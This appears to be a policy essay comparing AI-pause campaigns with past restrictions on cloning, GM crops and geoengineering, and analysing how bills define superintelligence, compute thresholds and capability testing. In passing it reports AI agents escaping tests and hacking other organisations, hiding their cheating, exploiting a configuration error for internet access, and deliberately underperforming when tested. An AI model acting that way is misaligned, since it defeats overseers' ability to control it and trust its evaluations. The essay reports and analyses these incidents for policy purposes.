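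The assumption about adoption is generous, because many European farmers do not have enough caterpillar damage to make modified maize worth its price. The result also depends on how much the crops raise yields. *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments* cites an estimate by Qaim of a 22 per cent yield advantage, but that is an average across many countries, and the gains have been larger in poor ones. The National Academies committee found no sign in American national statistics that modified crops had made yields rise faster.

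Higher yields do not necessarily save forests either, because cheaper feed may lead people to eat more meat. *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* (Smyth, Phillips and Castle, 2024) concludes that the crops help to limit climate change but describes the evidence as still evolving. *Genetically modified crops aren't a solution to climate change* (Kenis and Van Dyck) rejects the idea altogether. The estimate could also be too low in one respect, since it covers only existing crops. Europe's restriction probably did cause some extra emissions, but 33 million tonnes looks more like the saving possible in favourable conditions than the likely one.

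### Stem cells without cloning

People who oppose a restriction can also overestimate the harm it would do. Supporters of research cloning warned that a ban would deny patients new treatments. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University found a way to make genetically matched stem cells without cloning. They added four genes to ordinary mouse cells, which then behaved much like stem cells from an embryo. A year later two groups did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells requires no eggs or embryos.

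Ian Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly, said in 2007 that he would give up cloning human embryos in favour of reprogramming adult cells into stem cells. In 2014 Japanese doctors gave a patient with failing eyesight the first transplant of tissue grown from reprogrammed cells. A ban on research cloning would therefore have harmed patients much less than its opponents had forecast. Before 2013 it would have done them little harm anyway, because nobody had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

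Campaigners cannot assume that a substitute will appear. Yamanaka found his four genes by testing 24 candidates, many of which he chose because they were important in embryonic stem cells. A wider ban that also stopped work on those cells might have delayed the discovery. Still, an estimate of the harm a restriction does should subtract the benefits people could plausibly get another way.

### Arguments about precaution

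Bautista, in *CA stops GMO production*, reports that the Philippine court stopped Golden Rice for lack of "full scientific certainty" about its effects. In GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*, campaigners praised the judges for upholding the precautionary principle. The best-known statement of that principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is weaker than the court's standard. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection, but it does not require anyone to prove that a technology is safe.

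The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Almost every choice carries some risk, including the choice to forbid something. If a government may not take any step that might cause serious harm, it can neither allow genetically modified food, which might damage the environment, nor ban it, since cheaper and healthier food might save lives. The principle then forbids both action and inaction. Sunstein thought it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear a new technology more than a familiar disease.

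Wesseler and Zilberman cite a related argument from the philosopher Henk van den Belt, who compared strong precaution to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. But nobody can rule out a jealous Odin who would punish them for worshipping God. Likewise, anyone who restricts a technology because of a barely possible catastrophe also has to consider an equally speculative catastrophe from doing without it.

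Defenders reply that the two errors are often unequal. A government that wrongly delays a product can usually allow it later, but it may be unable to recall a harmful organism that has spread. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has value in itself. Nassim Taleb and colleagues went further in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when one possible outcome is total ruin, because no later gain can make up for it. They would apply strict precaution only to harms that could spread worldwide. They included genetically modified crops in this category, a claim much more doubtful than their general argument.

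Sunstein accepts part of this reply, since he supports special precautions against catastrophes even when nobody can estimate their probability. The disagreement is mostly about which technologies qualify. Irreversibility alone can't determine which ones do, because delay can also cause irreversible harm. Wesseler and Zilberman classed about 74 per cent of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible, since they consisted of preventing children's deaths and permanent eye damage.

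## Applying the tests to AI pause campaigns

Campaigners for a pause in AI development fear an irreversible harm (the loss of human control or even human extinction). They want governments to act before anyone can prove that this harm would happen, but they face some of the most valuable businesses in the world.

### The groups, marches and letters

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants a halt to the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A Guardian report of October 2026, which Formosa Deportiva reposted, describes it as a confederation of groups in 17 countries. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from companies' tests and broke into other organisations' computers. After the best-known break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week in September when the researcher Jacob Coxon left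 the AI company Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These figures count people who offered to help, and many may have done nothing further.

Pull The Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Its members interrupt industry dinners and conferences. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group is not "anti-AI" and is asking the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies that can make binding decisions. An assembly could vote to let development continue, so the group is not strictly campaigning for a pause.

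The two groups marched together in London in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people were there at the peak, while Pull The Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. On 21 November, PauseAI's British branch led hundreds of people to Downing Street, according to A News's *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Neither A News nor Yeni Şafak gives a more exact count, so this march may or may not have been larger than February's. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* announces another march for 5 December.

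Open letters have attracted a wider range of supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 40 organisations, including teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and PauseAI, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Common Dreams reports that a third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", has widespread support among people in the industry. It asks the US government to lead in creating an international regulator that would deliberately slow AI development. Slowing development is a weaker demand than prohibiting it, so adding up the signatures on all three letters would overstate support for a pause.

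### A future product from an existing industry

Companies already sell chatbots and coding tools built on current AI models, and people use them every day. No company is known to have built superintelligence, and the successors to current models are still planned or unfinished. A pause would forbid those successors but leave current models on sale. The campaign is therefore anticipatory in what it targets, although the industry it faces already exists.

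On 19 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier AI company to list its shares, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It disclosed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. It also disclosed a net loss of $104 billion, mostly from changes in the value of its financing agreements, and about $895 billion in commitments for computing capacity (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). The figures for its rival OpenAI are unconfirmed. A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year (cited in The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion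 in late September. OpenAI declined to comment.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company needs to grow a great deal to pay for them, and much of that growth probably depends on better models. A pause would therefore threaten Anthropic even though it would ban nothing the company sells today. The leading companies might still accept a pause that also bound all their rivals, since they could keep selling current models without paying to train new ones.

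Harrison judged in 2023 that AI companies probably spent no more on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the late 1990s, though he thought this could change. By his figures, American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, a single network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

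The list of people who would profit from a pause is much weaker. Actors and illustrators who compete with AI are natural allies, and Harrison recommended that campaigners seek them out. But a pause on future models would leave in use the current ones they already compete with.

### Training, release or use

A campaign could try to stop companies from training new models, releasing them or selling them to particular users. PauseAI wants to stop training, the process in which a company runs large amounts of data through a model in data centres. A dangerous system might do harm before any customer uses it, as the break-ins during tests suggest, so a rule that only withheld market approval could come too late.

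Training is also the step where outsiders have the least say. In the United States, a company does not need anyone's approval to train a more powerful model, and outsiders may not know that it has started. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a law requiring developers to post details of their training runs in a public database.

A government could instead require permission before release, as the EU does for modified crops. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would combine this requirement with a pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need approval to deploy them. It would also ban superintelligence permanently.

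Customers have less reason to boycott AI than European supermarkets had to boycott modified ingredients, because they find AI useful, whereas the supermarkets gave up almost nothing by dropping modified soya. Anthropic's five largest customers also provide only about a quarter of its revenue, so persuading all five would leave most of the business untouched. AI developers' suppliers are no more likely to join a boycott. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those due to buy shares in Anthropic when it listed, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

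Local councils may have more power to obstruct AI than any customer, because data centres need land, electricity and usually planning permission. Developers plan at least 21 in Scotland, where one rural charity's list of supporters has grown from 400 to 4,000. A council can refuse a data centre in much the same way as Alameda's stopped the cloud-brightening test, but the company can still train its model somewhere else. Refusals would slow development much only if there were enough of them to make computing capacity scarce or expensive.

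AI pause campaigns differ most from Europe's campaigns against modified crops in what happens when nobody decides. A modified crop stayed off the European market until officials approved it, so five governments could keep it out by withholding their votes. In the United States, a new AI model goes ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and the president can veto that law.

### Substitutes for visible harm

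Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, predicted in September 2026 that governments would not act until AI started killing people. But Europe halted modified crops even though the crops had not killed anyone. Opponents of the crops relied partly on alarm about mad cow disease, whereas AI campaigners have trigger events that involve the technology itself. The jump in sign-ups suggests that those events moved at least some people.

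AI pause campaigns also have warnings from insiders. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Coxon called for a ban on self-improving AI at a protest outside the company's headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows less about what Anthropic's managers expect than it seems. It is still probably more useful to campaigners than anything Monsanto told its investors about modified seed.

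Campaigners also point to harms that people can already see, but a pause is poorly suited to addressing them. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, found that people he met outside a London Underground station worried about children's thinking skills and sloppy office work, and that mostly young people mentioned everyone dying. In an American poll, 53 per cent of people were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. A government could respond to these concerns with rules on classrooms and power stations while letting AI training continue.

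For this reason, some people who worry about catastrophe do not want a broad coalition. The writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would end up promoting misguided proposals. PauseAI US, by contrast, welcomes anyone who supports its solutions, whatever their reasons. The cloning campaign suggests that mixed motives are harmless until legislators have to choose between two versions of a ban. At that point, each group may prefer no law to the other's version.

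A few activists have tried to create urgency through personal sacrifice. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In August Wynd Kaufmyn was jailed for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. In April somebody had thrown a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, thinks that even non-violent disruption such as blocking roads would help the companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

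### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

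These pauses are useful evidence that a halt is possible, since the companies stopped training at short notice and survived. They are poor evidence that restraint will last, because each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and aimed to repair its security before carrying on. Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. Two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, and in October they said they had not verified the fixes.

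A public promise binds a company slightly more than a private decision, because breaking it is embarrassing. When Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February the company had weakened an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An AI company that kept a promise to stop for years would be giving up its next main product, whereas Monsanto gave up little when it promised not to sell sterile seed.

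### Political allies since 2023

Harrison concluded in 2023 that the lack of political allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause and outweighed his reasons for optimism. Opponents of genetically modified crops had allies among Green ministers in several governments, while it was unclear whether any policymaker supported a pause in AI. Some politicians who took the danger seriously wanted their own country to develop AI faster.

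His conclusion is now only partly true. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill he introduced with Sanders. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a ban on superintelligence. There are signs of support on the right too, since Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

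But these allies do not control a government. Individual legislators introduced both bills, and the American one had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Trump has resisted broad oversight and wants companies to police themselves. Tangermann writes that lawmakers who ran against data centres are set to take control of Congress early in 2027. Their victory may help local campaigns, but opposing a data centre does not commit them to a pause on training. Trump could also veto a bill that imposed one.

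The heads of the leading AI companies are uncertain allies for the campaigners. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight, whereas Monsanto never did so as publicly for modified crops. Yet none of them has agreed to stop while rivals continue. In February the London marchers demanded that chief executives publicly support a pause. By November the companies had moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger, but had moved less towards supporting a pause.

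### Are the three precedents any use?

The table compares AI with the three main cases.

| | Cloning a baby | Growing modified crops in Europe | Geoengineering field tests | Training more powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree first? | Depended on the country | EU authorities | Whoever controlled the site | In the US, nobody outside the company |
| Who was already earning money? | Nobody | Seed companies, mostly abroad | Nobody before 2022 | Companies selling earlier models |
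| Did many people want the product? | No | Shoppers did not | Not applicable to the tests | Yes, judging by sales of current models |
| Could one country protect itself alone? | Largely | Largely | From local effects | Not from a catastrophe that began abroad |

The strongest case for using the precedents comes from genetically modified crops. Powerful companies were selling a product that worked, no disaster had happened, and the protests were small, yet campaigners won a restriction that has lasted for more than 25 years. That result counts against the claim that a pause is hopeless because the industry is rich. The precedents also show which questions to ask when looking for weaknesses, and these apply to AI even if the answers differ: whether anyone has a veto, whether users would miss the product, and whether the coalition agrees on what to ban.

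The strongest objection concerns the last row of the table. France could keep modified maize out of its fields whatever American farmers did, but a French ban on training powerful AI would not protect French people from a catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese system. American opponents of a pause argue that China would continue anyway. Sanders replies that the two countries could negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. If he is right, arms control is the better comparison for that part of the problem, and the three cases offer little evidence about it. Harrison avoided this difficulty by asking about a temporary pause imposed by the United States alone, which he thought possible because of American control over advanced chips.

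Demand is another serious difference. AI users are more like the livestock farmers who kept buying modified feed than the shoppers who did without modified soya. They might object less than the farmers would have, because a pause would leave them with the models they already have. But they would still lose improvements that companies have taught them to expect.

The precedents are three cases chosen after their results were known, so they can reasonably be used to identify what a pause campaign lacks, but not to estimate its chance of success. They are also a limited guide to how quickly a campaign could succeed. Miller takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which took two decades to win its first ban. That is far too long for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. The European halt on crops took about two years from the first national ban,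 and opponents of SCoPEx stopped its first flight within weeks of their open letter, but in both cases somebody already had the power to refuse permission.

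## Defining an AI system that has not been built

A law to pause AI has to specify which models companies may not build. Drafters cannot examine a superintelligence, so most of them describe what one would be able to do. A statute that banned superintelligence without defining it could seem to ban every chatbot, because President Trump told his administration in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

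### Two versions of the Sanders and Casar definition

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The published definition became narrower in between. The first column below comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they issued with the announcement. The second comes from their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted.

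| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| How widely | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that fall just short | Covered if somebody can "easily" modify them | Not mentioned |
| Threat to the state | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

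The bill text follows the later wording on the main point. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) writes that the bill would make a system illegal if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. Artificial general intelligence, which is still theoretical, would equal human reasoning, and people in the field generally use "superintelligence" for AI that would surpass it (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). The first summary described a permanent ban on both. Under the later wording, a company could eventually build a system that equals people, if regulators approved it.

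Changing "a broad range" to "most" also excludes some systems from the definition. A model as good as people at law, programming and translation, but poor at everything else, arguably covers a broad range of domains, though not most of them.

The words "or tasks" could bring some of these systems back under the ban. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks in ten domains, with 40 in programming, 20 in mathematics and five in each of the other eight. A system that outperforms people only at programming and mathematics would do so in two of the ten domains but at 60 of the 100 tasks. Whoever writes the list would therefore decide much of what the ban covers.

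None of these phrases specifies which people to compare the system with. A model could beat the average adult at organic chemistry and still be worse than any working chemist. The ban starts much later if the system is compared with the best human in each field than if it is compared with a typical person.

The second test does not depend on comparisons with people, but its wording affects which systems it covers. To "plan and execute" a catastrophe, a system has to do most of the work itself. The release of 23 September says only that the system has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", which could include a narrow program that designs viruses for a terrorist to make. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, like Stan's, describes the bill as requiring the system to plan and execute the harm.

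### Warning signs that already exist

The bill also covers what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

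Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force. The sponsors wrote in their release that AI models can already create new viruses and automate research on building smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July tried to hide their cheating, which is deception in the ordinary sense of the word.

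How much this matters depends on how the law treats a precursor. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display these traits, while Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats one of them, self-modification, as a warning sign. A ban on any system that can deceive people would probably make the leading chatbots illegal at once, whereas a duty to monitor deception, and to remove the ability where possible, would leave most of them on sale. The release gives the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence both jobs for "dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands.

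### The systems to be paused

For the temporary pause, the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, defines "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The pause would therefore stop work on new models trained with far less computation than today's best ones, though Casar said it would not pause all AI systems.

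The pause would start at once and last until the new department had written its rules and was fully staffed. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development.

The "fully staffed" condition is risky because a president who disliked the department could extend the pause for years by leaving posts empty. The lack of an ethics board similarly blocked American funding for embryo research until 1993. If a president instead disliked the pause, they could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules.

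### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would restrict the precursors of superintelligence and start talks on an international agreement.

The bill's central definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers AI that can seriously damage British security because of its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not require comparing the system with human intelligence, so it avoids arguments about whether to use average people or experts as the standard.

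But this definition covers some systems that are not superintelligent and misses some dangerous ones. A hacking program that could shut down police communications across the country might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. The definition might exclude a system that taught a terrorist to make a pathogen, because the damage would come from the disease and not from the system's power over the authorities. The word "circumvent" is broad enough to include a program that helped a company evade an inspection, but the requirement of serious damage to national security rules out most such cases.

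The bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP, and these rarely pass. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel points to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who want binding rules on the most powerful AI, which is a weaker demand than a ban.

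### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a language model before they start. The usual formula is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, $N$ counts only those.

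Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (7 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{24}$$

This total is 16 per cent below the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. An inspector can check it against the hardware. If the company used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity, they performed 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the training would have taken 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days. A company that claimed the same total but had run those chips for three months would need to explain the discrepancy.

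The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as the American bill but imposes much milder rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Anyone may still train such a model, but the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception.

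Some treaty proposals set a lower limit and enforce it more strictly. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. The model in the example would be legal under the American pause but would exceed this limit by a factor of more than eight.

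In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) also tried a definition that requires no calculations about training. It drafted a moratorium on new AI data centres, which it defined by their "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items". Inspectors can see a building, but they cannot tell from its size what model someone is training inside.

### How the limit loses its meaning

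Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model two years later with an eighth of the computation, about 10^24 operations. A fixed limit would then permit systems it was meant to stop.

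Developers can also improve a model after its main training. If the company used another 2 × 10^24 operations to train the example model to solve harder problems, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25. The model would exceed the limit only if the law added the two stages together, as the EU does by counting "cumulative" computation. Training a small model on a large model's answers creates a similar difficulty, because most of the computation behind the small model's abilities is counted in the large model's total.

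Computation used while the model is running does not count. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they run for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model could write 10 million tokens of reasoning on one problem using 4 × 10^18 operations, about one two-millionth of the number used to train it. A customer could run thousands of copies on a problem without affecting whether the model was legal.

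### One model under several definitions

Suppose the example model does most office work about as well as an experienced employee when given a day for each problem. It programs better than almost anyone. It can break into poorly defended government networks, but it cannot modify itself, and no tester thinks it could overthrow a state.

The table includes one more American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, its testing programme would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, "match or exceed human cognition across most domains", and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

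| Definition | Does it cover the example model? |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Yes, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Not if the comparison is with experienced employees, but perhaps if it is with average adults |
| Sobel | Perhaps, if the break-ins could seriously damage national security |
| S. 2938 | Probably not, because it cannot modify itself |
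| 10^25 operations (American pause, EU presumption) | No |
| 10^24 operations (treaty proposal) | Yes |

Only the two limits on computation can be applied without judging the model's abilities, and they give different results for the example model. Readers will prefer the lower limit if they worry about the break-ins and the higher one if they think the model is harmless, but neither limit measures break-ins.

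### Who would measure capability, and when

A regulator cannot test a system that does not exist. Before training, developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a model will predict text, but they are worse at forecasting which skills it will gain. Under a pure outcome test, a company might therefore learn that it had broken the law only after building the system. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which might be difficult if the system could disempower humanity.

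Testing during training would narrow this gap. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for example, called for tests after every fourfold increase in a model's effective computation, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. A law could require similar tests and forbid the next stage of training until someone outside the company had seen the results. A sudden gain between two tests would still go unnoticed for a while.

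The tests themselves have several weaknesses:

1. A good result proves that a system can do something, but a poor one does not prove that it can't. The testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.
2. Systems sometimes behave differently under test. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported in 2024 that some models deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of their skills.
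3. Systems can cheat. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Either way, the score would have been a poor guide to their ability.

Tests also become saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects published in 2020, is an early example. GPT-3 got about 44 per cent right that year, and GPT-4 got about 86 per cent in 2023, close to the estimated 90 per cent for experts. If people and machines both score near the maximum, the test cannot show whether the machine "exceeds" human performance. Even if a system clearly beat people on multiple-choice chemistry questions, a company could argue that the test does not measure the ability to practise chemistry.

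A regulator needs a supply of new and harder tests, and somebody has to decide when to replace the old ones. If the developer decides, it can avoid a ban by choosing tests that its model will fail. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests, and an AI company facing a permanent ban would have a stronger motive to cheat.

Government testing is the obvious alternative. S. 2938 would create a federal testing programme. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn proposes a programme in the Department of Energy that would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. The department already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff who can test these systems. It would also need access to unreleased models.

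### The charge of vagueness

Anyone who broke the Sanders and Casar ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for defendants whose past crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A defendant charged under the ban could argue that the phrase "most domains" is also too vague.

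The drafters can reasonably reply that the clause in *Johnson* required judges to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate its risk, while a court hearing a superintelligence case could examine a particular system and its test results. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. The bill would also require a company to submit its plans before development, so the company could ask the department whether its planned system would be legal before risking prison. The department's rules could specify the domains, the tests and the people to compare the system with.

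The drafters can also argue that companies may be tempted to build right up to a precise limit. If the harm might be irreversible, a company unsure whether its next system would be superintelligent should probably stop and ask. This argument is weaker for the precursors, because a company cannot keep a safe distance from traits that its current products already have. Not everyone who shares the sponsors' worries is persuaded, either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

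### Using both kinds of test

A limit on computation and a test of abilities fail for different reasons, so a law that uses both can correct some of the mistakes of each. A company can tell from the limit, before training, whether it needs permission. Regulators can then use the test to exempt a large but harmless model, such as one that only forecasts the weather, or to stop a small but dangerous one.

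The way the law joins them matters a great deal. Suppose that a computation limit covers 80 per cent of dangerous models, that tests recognise 70 per cent of them, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If a model is restricted when it fails either check, the law covers

$$1 - (0.2 \times 0.3) = 94\%$$

of the dangerous models. If it has to fail both, the law covers only 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. A government that tests only models above the limit gets the second result, perhaps without noticing, because it never examines the small ones.

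The EU avoids this problem on paper, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users. The Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence also applies to systems of any size. In both cases, somebody first has to suspect that a small model is dangerous, but regulators will mostly be watching the large ones.

The limit will also need regular changes. The Commission can amend the EU's limit without a new law, whereas a number fixed in an American statute stays until Congress votes again. To keep pace with algorithms improving at the rate Epoch estimated, a government would have to cut a limit of 10^25 to 10^24 after about 27 months, and to 10^23 after another 27. Each cut would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities, many of which would have had no reason to oppose the original law.
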